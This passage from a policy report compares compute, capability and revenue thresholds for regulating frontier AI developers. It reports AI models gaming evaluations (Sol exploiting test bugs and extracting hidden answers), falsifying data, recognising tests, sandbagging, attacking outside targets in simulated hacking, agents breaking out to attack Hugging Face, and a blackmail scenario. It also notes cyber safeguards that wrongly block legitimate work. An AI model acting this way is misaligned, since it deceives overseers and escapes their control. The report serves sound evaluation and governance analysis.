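| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that it gave the help with weapons covered by ASL-3, one of Anthropic's safety levels | Release with ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution | Release with the safeguards for High |
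| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution | Release with stronger cyber safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Pause of internal work that lacked stricter controls |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Release two days later, with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra the night before announcing it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evaluations and the views of experts. The company said it was isolating test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

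These precautions required more compute and delayed work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored, and reports that many jobs were still on hold 11 days after the finding. The company had also paused some training for two weeks, but it attributed that partly to the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of the effect of a capability finding alone.

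By September OpenAI had enough evidence to name Astra its first Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the new safeguards could mistakenly block legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's tests also show that ability and risk are different. Astra was better at hacking than the previous model, but with cyber safeguards in place it refused 91.5% of a set of harmful requests designed to get round those safeguards, compared with 59% for the previous model.

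Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. It had come to the same conclusions about Claude Mythos 5 in June, but called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources.

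The decision depended on how Anthropic worded the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. To meet the new version, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a natural reading it sets a higher bar, because a model could help a moderately resourced team a great deal without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. It is unknown whether the new wording changed the result for any model.

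CB-2 is also difficult for outsiders to check. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed this finding, emphasises how much it depends on tests that need a lot of human work. Another group cannot simply rerun such tests on a computer.

### Cannot rule out

OpenAI's finding of 7 August was in effect a rebuttable presumption that the company imposed on itself. Preliminary results raised the possibility that Astra was Critical, so OpenAI applied stricter controls until it had evidence either way. A rule that applied only to confirmed Critical models would have left Astra under the ordinary controls for another 25 days. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 records the same precautionary approach.

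A presumption of this kind makes sense when mistakes in one direction are much worse than in the other. A company that applies it to a harmless model loses some weeks and some money, but if the company waits for proof that a dangerous model is dangerous, an attack could happen in the meantime, perhaps during the tests themselves.

Neither company has said how much doubt triggers the presumption. Suppose testers are 80% confident that a model is below a threshold. One company might judge that the model has not reached the threshold, while another might say it cannot rule the ability out. In a similar case, Anthropic expressed considerable doubt about CB-2 in its statement on Mythos 5, but kept to its judgement that the model was below the threshold.

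In the EU, the Commission decides whether a company has rebutted the presumption about compute. OpenAI decided for itself whether the evidence on Astra was good enough, using a threshold that it had written and could change. Anthropic has further loosened the link between thresholds and decisions. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, the version of its policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment can include more evidence, but an outsider would find it harder to say that the company had broken its policy.

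### Capability in the EU Act

The EU Act's test of "high-impact capabilities" is a relative capability threshold. It measures how close a model's capabilities are to those of the most advanced models, not whether the model can perform any specific task.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a possible way of measuring it in 2025, as one of six external studies (European Commission, 2025). Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine several benchmark results into one score. They use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences among models. Their example, based on more than 30 models and four benchmarks, gives

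Score = 2.60*M* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*L* + 1.98*H* − 5.25

where each letter is the fraction of questions a model answers correctly. *M* is MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, *G* is GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions, *L* is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, and *H* is HumanEval, a programming test.

The regulator would choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold. The study's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A model with 70% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on the science questions in GPQA-diamond, 50% on mathematics and 85% on programming would score 0.78, below the threshold. Ten more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would raise its score to 1.10, above the threshold.

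Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest starting with the cheapest test, so that weaker developers don't have to pay for all of them. A model that scored below an illustrative 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no more testing. Models that passed would move on to the science and mathematics tests, and only those that did well enough would go on to expensive tests in which they act as programmers.

This procedure costs little to run and would probably exempt Northgate's weak model. It could also exempt Alder's model, because a score of 60% on MMLU-Pro would end the assessment at the first step, before anyone tested the model's hacking ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise the general problem, warning that programming benchmarks are weak evidence of biological abilities. They intend their score to identify the most advanced general models, and they leave open whether it is suitable for identifying systemic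 risk.

The measure would also need regular updates. Once leading models answer nearly everything correctly, a test no longer separates them, and Hobbhahn and colleagues thought in 2025 that HumanEval might already have reached that point. They recommend revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. As with a relative compute threshold, a model could then lose its classification only because rivals had improved. Six-month revisions would be difficult if each one needed a delegated act that the European Parliament or Council could block.

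Companies might deliberately score badly to stay below the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores would make a product look poor to customers, and that the regulator's own results should prevail if the regulator gets much better performance with the same methods. The first reply is reasonable for a company that sells access to its model, but weak for one that uses the model only internally.

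The study is advice from outside experts and does not represent the Commission's position. For now, companies have a legal definition of high-impact capabilities but no official score that a model must reach to meet it.

### American proposals

American legislators have mostly avoided using AI abilities to decide which developers are covered. The bill from Sanders and Casar defines superintelligence partly by abilities, but its purpose is a ban. The FRONTIER Act covers developers based on compute, revenue and spending, and abilities matter only inside the frameworks that large developers write for themselves. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Act would set obligations according to what a system can do, but the bill's text doesn't support that description.

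SB 53 takes a similar approach. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says it requires developers to be more transparent about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The public can therefore learn where each company sets its thresholds, and the legislature doesn't have to set one. SB 53 also offers some protection against unannounced changes, because a large developer that significantly changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act would impose the same duty. If rewording CB-2 counts as a significant change, Anthropic has to explain publicly why it made the change, but it can still choose the wording.

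Legislators know that this leaves out some dangerous models. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. The federal FRONTIER Act would make it harder to cover such models. As introduced, it lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which usually justify a lower threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives text also does not let the official add a capability test.

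The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, comes closer to using test results. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody could deploy such a model without complying. Testers would look for dangers that, according to Biometric Update, include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior". The energy secretary could propose another definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it.

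### The circularity objection

The main objection to a statutory capability threshold is that it seems circular. If the duty to test applies only to models with a dangerous ability, a developer has to test its model to find out whether the duty applies. A careful company would test anyway, but a careless one would have no evidence that the law covers it, and a cynical one would have a good reason not to test.

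Under the EU AI Act's definition, a company can't be sure whether its model has high-impact capabilities if it has never compared the model with the most advanced ones. Recital 111 of the Act says that people may understand a model's full abilities better only after its release. By then, some harm may already be possible.

The usual reply is to divide the law into two stages. Compute, which a developer knows without testing the model, triggers a duty to test. The results trigger the heavier duties, such as an outside audit, an immediate report to the regulator or stricter security. This matches Koessler and colleagues' division of labour, and it removes the circularity for every model above the compute threshold. It also removes much of a compute rule's over-inclusion, because a weak model like Northgate's would only have to be tested.

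Alder would still be exempt if the compute threshold stayed at 10^25. But a duty to run only basic tests can apply to many more models than a duty to undergo an audit. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest rejecting a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Six tests at those limits would take $6,000 and 18 days of work, or about $24,000 in total if a day's work costs $1,000. Testing 500 models a year would then cost about $12 million, less than the expected loss from a 2% chance of a $1 billion disaster. A legislature could therefore set the first stage at 10^24. This would include Alder's model, at 6 × 10^24, though one of the tests would have to measure hacking. Smaller specialised models, such as those for designing molecules, would still not be covered.

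Basic tests can show which models need slower evaluation by experts, but they cannot settle whether a model has reached a level like Critical or CB-2. Even this screening depends on how well test scores reflect what a model can do.

What the second stage requires also affects how honestly companies test. Anthropic's draft bill has one trigger of this kind, which would give an outside evaluator who identified an imminent threat 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to The News International. That standard is very high, because a model can have a serious new ability for months before anyone could call the threat imminent. OpenAI's August finding about Astra would probably not have met that standard.

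A lower trigger, such as a developer's statement that it cannot rule out an ability, would give regulators an earlier warning. OpenAI published such a statement voluntarily within a day, and another company could have kept its finding private. But if such a statement automatically led to an audit and a delay, developers would be slower to make one. Their testers might stop at the first reassuring result, or describe the same doubt as a judgement that the model had not reached the threshold.

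A legislature could reduce this temptation by applying the heavier duties to every model that fails the basic tests until its developer shows, with evidence an outsider can examine, that the model lacks the ability. Developers would then have a reason to test their models thoroughly, because those that skipped the expert work would keep the heavier duties.

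## Measuring models whose internal workings cannot be read

A developer cannot prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability by letting an inspector look at the weights. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and examine its 405 billion weights, but they are only numbers, and nobody knows how to work out from them a list of what the model can do. Researchers call models opaque for this reason. A programmer can search an ordinary program for the lines that send email, but there is no comparable way to search a model's weights for the ability to break into a browser.

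Regulators therefore have to infer a model's ability from its behaviour. One working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, but a hundred failed attempts do not prove that it can't. If a model succeeds at a certain attack 0.3% of the time, testers who make 100 independent attempts have a 74% chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one. When a model fails *n* independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3/*n*. Applying that limit to a criminal's attempts also assumes that the testers used the model as skilfully as the criminal would.

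### A line at 24 hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time that people would need for tasks the model completes half the time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results, roughly

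*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Suppose a law required extra reports from any developer whose model had a time horizon above 24 hours. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

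| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Sol is below the line in the first row and above it in the other two. If *β* were 1, its chance of completing a 24-hour task would be 32% in the first row, 75% in the second and at least 92% in the third. Agreeing on a scoring method wouldn't settle which side of the line Sol is on, because the intervals in the first two rows both include 24 hours.

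None of the treatments is clearly right. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Discarding them removed all the data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. If a law used METR's usual method, a model that cheated more would get a lower score and might escape the duty to report.

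METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying partly on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Experts can reasonably reach a judgement this way, but a threshold applied like this is no longer a bright-line rule.

Weaker models are easier to place above or below 24 hours. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That range is wide, but all of it is far below 24 hours.

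### The software around the model

To play a game or attack a computer, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it what is happening, records earlier steps and carries out its choices. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

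ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
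| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra would be below a legal threshold of 80% in every row with the first harness and above it in every row with the second. For a disclosure law, the higher scores are the better guide to danger, because attackers would use whichever features worked best. ARC Prize reasonably prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it, like many other outlets, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A regulator applying the EU's test of whether a model matches the most advanced ones could make the same mistake.

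The low scores are a case of weak elicitation, meaning that testers have not brought out a model's best performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without changing the model. The official harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to keep working out each game from scratch.

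OpenAI found the problem because the low score puzzled its researchers, and the company had a commercial reason to want a higher one. A developer whose model does badly on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge has a reason to want the score to stay low, since that could spare it a legal duty.

Thorough elicitation is also expensive. The 12 runs in the table cover a single benchmark and cost about $360,000 in total. Each run cost more than the $1,000 per benchmark that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest as a limit.

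### Abilities that appear after the test

A well-run test measures the model with the tools available at the time. In another harness, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For one maze game, Astra built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. Customers connect models to many more tools, including some that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

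The developer can also build new products on a model it has already tested. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to its public safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covering "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and new software around the same weights probably counts as neither.

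A legislature could require developers to repeat their tests every six months, or whenever they release a product that lets a model act with much less supervision. A six-month schedule would be easier to enforce, but some of the tests would be redundant.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested, because it may behave differently than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 recorded conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Its main measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google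 each scored higher than older ones from the same company.

This shows that the models can recognise tests when asked to, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer. The choice of samples also affects the scores. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in how test-like the real sessions seemed came from which model had produced them, enough to change the ranking of the models.

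Models' written reasoning provides evidence that they recognise tests without being prompted. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The older GPT-5.5 mentioned it in 27.7% of samples at extra-high effort. These figures are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic likewise reports that Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant but "not always verbalized".

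In another Apollo test, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests and saw frequent signs that Astra recognised it was being tested. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. The institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks, so it cannot say whether Astra would attack real targets.

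A threshold based on what a model can do is less affected by this problem than one based on what it tends to do. A model that produces a working exploit has the ability, even if it recognised that it was being tested. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model might have done better if it had not recognised the test.

### Tests that have become too easy

Leading models can saturate a benchmark by solving nearly all of it, as may have happened to HumanEval by 2025. Models have since saturated Anthropic's hacking tests. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, notes that the model scored about 100% on the hacking benchmark Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each task. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that it can "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" in hacking.

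A model with a near-perfect score on a test is above any threshold set on that test. But if every leading model scores that well, the threshold will cover them all and won't help the regulator decide which needs urgent attention. A harder test takes time to build, and legislators would have to name it in the law or let an agency choose it.

Developers have responded by comparing new models with old ones. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning is sound as long as the decision about Mythos 5 was right, but an error in that decision could make every later decision that relies on it wrong.

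In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's approach to that model in similar terms. Anthropic judged Opus 5 roughly as capable as its Mythos models and therefore below the thresholds they had not reached. Mowshowitz accepts the logic but objects that the tests of autonomy are fully saturated and the company is going "on vibes". Because Anthropic relies on the comparison with Mythos, some of its doubt about CB-2 for Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5.

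*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related criticism of the card for another Anthropic model. It finds that several of the card's reassuring conclusions depend on comparisons or tests that the card's own findings put in doubt, though it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

### Written reasoning

Evaluators read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, for example to check whether it solved a problem or cheated. But this reasoning is also text the model produced, and it may not match the computation that determined the answer.

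Astra's written reasoning is less useful to evaluators than its predecessor's. OpenAI found that it was often shorter and left out evidence that a monitor would need. In one set of medical questions, the researchers added information that shifted Astra's answers, but the justifications in its written reasoning seemed unrelated to that information. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without writing any reasoning may have grown about tenfold. When a model works that way, evaluators have no reasoning to read, although they can still examine what it does.

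OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes underperform or misbehave undetected when researchers told it to. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that the company would probably fail to catch a covert attempt.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, the numbers it produces while processing a text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that a model's current activity makes it more likely to produce, immediately or later.

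A model processes text through a series of layers. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in activity would alter the activity of the last layer, from which the model chooses its words. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

where *h* is the activity at the layer under study and *h*_final is the activity at the last layer. Multiplying *h* by *J* estimates what that activity would contribute to the last layer in a typical context. The researchers then convert the result into words as the model itself would, which gives a ranked list.

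The researchers also changed the model's internal activity to check that the words on the list affected its answers. When a model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears on the list although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

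The method has cast doubt on one safety test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail. But the words "fake" and "fictional" were on the list before it had written anything, and when the researchers switched off the patterns linked to recognising a test, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The original result therefore depended partly on the model recognising that the scenario was staged.

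Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model. It can identify only concepts that correspond to single words or parts of words in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss a plan that needs a longer description. Its results for the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. According to Anthropic, the lens can read less than a tenth of the model's total activity, and well-practised behaviour may bypass that part.

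The lens is also of limited use for disclosure laws because it shows only what is active while a model processes a particular text. An ability that the text does not call on may never appear. Evaluators could use the lens to challenge a reassuring test result, but finding nothing would not be enough to certify a model as harmless.

### What evaluators can examine

Using the lens requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for closed models. The standard argument for changing this is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and see the outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator see the weights and internal activity and train the model further. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" for information about how the company built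 and tested the model, such as its training data and internal results.

Each kind of access helps with different errors:

| Access | Use to an evaluator |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Can prove that an ability exists |
| Written reasoning, a version without safeguards and the developer's harness | Helps detect cheating and weak elicitation |
| Weights, internal activity and further training | Helps detect test recognition and bring out abilities that prompts miss |
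| Training records, internal results and incident reports | Helps show whether the model has seen the test before and how it behaves in real use |

For its evaluation of Sol, METR had the kind of access described in the second row and a little of the kind in the fourth. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version it called "railfree", the raw written reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also told METR about some internal incidents. METR believes that outsiders can't tell from an ordinary pre-release evaluation whether a model with fewer visible faults is actually better behaved, and that finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

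METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR understood that these teams would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

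Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if officials are investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model through the company's interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

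SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but does not require them to involve any. Under the FRONTIER Act, verification organisations could use a developer's unredacted records to learn how it had run its tests. They would also need to run the model themselves to find out whether better elicitation would change the results.

### Three legal responses

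Legislators can avoid having to read a model's internal workings by using a proxy such as training compute. This is the cheapest option for companies and regulators, but it misses models like Alder's, and the public bears any resulting harm.

A second response is to presume that a model has an ability until the developer rules it out. A law could apply the heavier duties unless the whole 95% interval for a model's time horizon was below 24 hours. On METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be exempt because its interval ends below six hours, while Sol would be covered because its interval reaches 40 hours. Imprecise tests produce wide intervals, so developers would have a reason to pay for better tests. But the heavier duties would also fall on companies whose models are harmless but hard to measure.

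The interval doesn't account for weak elicitation. If a poor harness cut Sol's measured time horizon to a fifth of its true length, the interval might run from 1 to 8 hours and Sol would be exempt. A developer that wants the exemption has little reason to look for such a fault, so someone else has to check the harness.

That is the main argument for the third response, requiring developers to give evaluators access. But the developer has to trust outsiders with its secrets, and every additional person or computer with access to the weights gives thieves another way to steal them. Casper and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by letting evaluators work through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the developer's control. Giving access also takes time, which could delay a release.

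The cost depends heavily on how many models need a thorough evaluation. Kumar and Manning expect roughly 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If each evaluation cost $1 million, testing those models would cost $15 million a year, while testing 200 would cost $200 million. Skilled evaluators may be harder to find than the money. A regulator that required thorough evaluations of 200 models would probably get hurried tests of all of them, including the 15 largest.

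## Revenue and spending cut-offs for developers

There are too few skilled evaluators to examine every capable model thoroughly, so a law has to decide whose models they should examine first. One way is to go by company size. A developer's revenue and research budget appear in its accounts, and a regulator can read them without knowing what the developer's models can do.

This approach is called entity-based regulation. Dean Ball, who had argued a year earlier that compute thresholds are ineffective, and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan make a detailed case for it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that danger comes from everything an AI company does, including work it never releases, and that models change too fast for a statute to describe, while the companies at the frontier change slowly. They add that nobody yet understands dangerous traits well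 enough to define them in law. They conclude that the law should identify companies, for example by their yearly spending on AI research, and regulate all their risky activities.

One sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

### Risks that no single model creates

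Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several dangers that a rule about models would miss. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent reckless decisions.

Models can also be more dangerous together. Suppose one model is a capable agent with no secret information about biology, and another is much weaker but was trained on unpublished data about biological weapons. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the first could act on information from the second. A hundred small models working together might also outperform a large one, even though none of them is near a compute threshold.

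The paper likens AI companies to banks rather than drug companies. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a company can do little to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, and American law regulates banks largely as institutions. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it and the developer has to keep watching for them.

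This premise is convincing, particularly for internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). But the premise supports broad duties more than it supports any particular trigger. A law can use a model to decide which companies it covers and then regulate the whole company. California already does some of this by requiring summaries of risk from internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid would have many of the same benefits, so their case for a trigger based on money has to rest on the other premises.

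### Whether companies change more slowly than models

The best evidence for the second premise is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations.

They also expect compute to become harder to count. If a model keeps learning after release, a regulator has to decide whether all the compute used to run it counts as training compute. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, someone has to decide whether the law also covers a small model built on that design. States could answer these questions differently, so the same nominal threshold could cover different models in different states.

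A rule about models must also specify when a changed model becomes a new one. Under an entity-based law, a company could instead report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and report major decisions as it makes them. OpenAI could not have left its always-on "dots" agents out of such reports on the ground that they run on an existing model. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act handles part of this problem differently, by treating an added feature as a substantial modification if it makes a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer must then publish a new transparency report.

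The list of leading companies seems fairly stable. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that the House draft of June 2026 would have covered, and all five were already prominent in 2025. Their finances are much less stable. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. A company growing that fast would go from $100 million a year to $500 million in about six months.

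Legislators would have to revise spending thresholds as well as compute thresholds, though most would find a company's budget easier to follow than its training methods. Cheaper computing brings more companies above a fixed compute threshold, but it lets a company build an equally capable model while staying below a fixed spending threshold.

### Duties that do not depend on test results

The third premise concerns incentives as well as ignorance. Unlike a capability threshold, a spending test gives a company no reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one doesn't change whether the law covers the company. This is an advantage, at least for deciding which companies must report.

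A spending test also exempts small companies, even if their work is dangerous. At the rough computing price used earlier, Alder's training run cost about $8 million. Even if Alder spent ten times as much on experiments, its total would be far below $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely to models behind the frontier, entity-based regulation may be inadequate, though still necessary for the leading companies. A second entity-based law might cover the smaller developers if there were few enough of them. Otherwise, governments might need strict controls on who may possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan have no very good answer for this case beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

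A footnote allows a cautious exception: a law could cover any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability. That could include Alder, but only after someone had found the ability.

### Reading the accounts

A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that few companies are at the frontier, so an attempt would be obvious.

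Honest companies would face a harder problem in deciding which spending counts. The sample clause covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason comparably to a typical human. Suppose a company spends $1.8 billion a year on a data centre that trains such models at night and serves customers during the day. The company would be exempt if it attributed 50% of the cost ($900 million) to research, but covered if it attributed 60% ($1.08 billion). Counting money therefore raises some of the same difficulties as counting compute, although auditors have long experience of dividing shared costs.

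The FRONTIER Act's spending test counts amounts "paid or incurred" for the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation of AI, however the company treats them in its accounts. If a laboratory buys $1.2 billion of chips for training, it probably has to count the whole sum at once, even if its accounts spread the cost over four years. The definition doesn't mention the cost of running finished models for customers. It covers AI of every kind, so a carmaker's spending on self-driving counts alongside its spending on language models.

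### The money tests

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act as amended and Illinois's SB 315 appear to use the same test. The June draft in the House also has a $500 million threshold, and Hendrix cites the law firm DLA Piper's view that the draft drew on all three states' laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, HB 286, that also used a $500 million threshold but failed in the state senate.

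The House draft had a single tier. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), every company in that tier would have needed a licensed auditor to check its compliance every six months. When the FRONTIER Act followed in July, its sponsors lowered the revenue figure, added a spending test and divided the larger companies into two tiers.

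Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover only companies that train very large models and meet one of two financial tests, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Rule | Model test | Money test | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, large developer | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Apparently as in California | Apparently as in California |
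| House draft, June 2026 | Frontier model | Over $500 million in revenue | One year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Above 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue *and* at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Previous 36 months |
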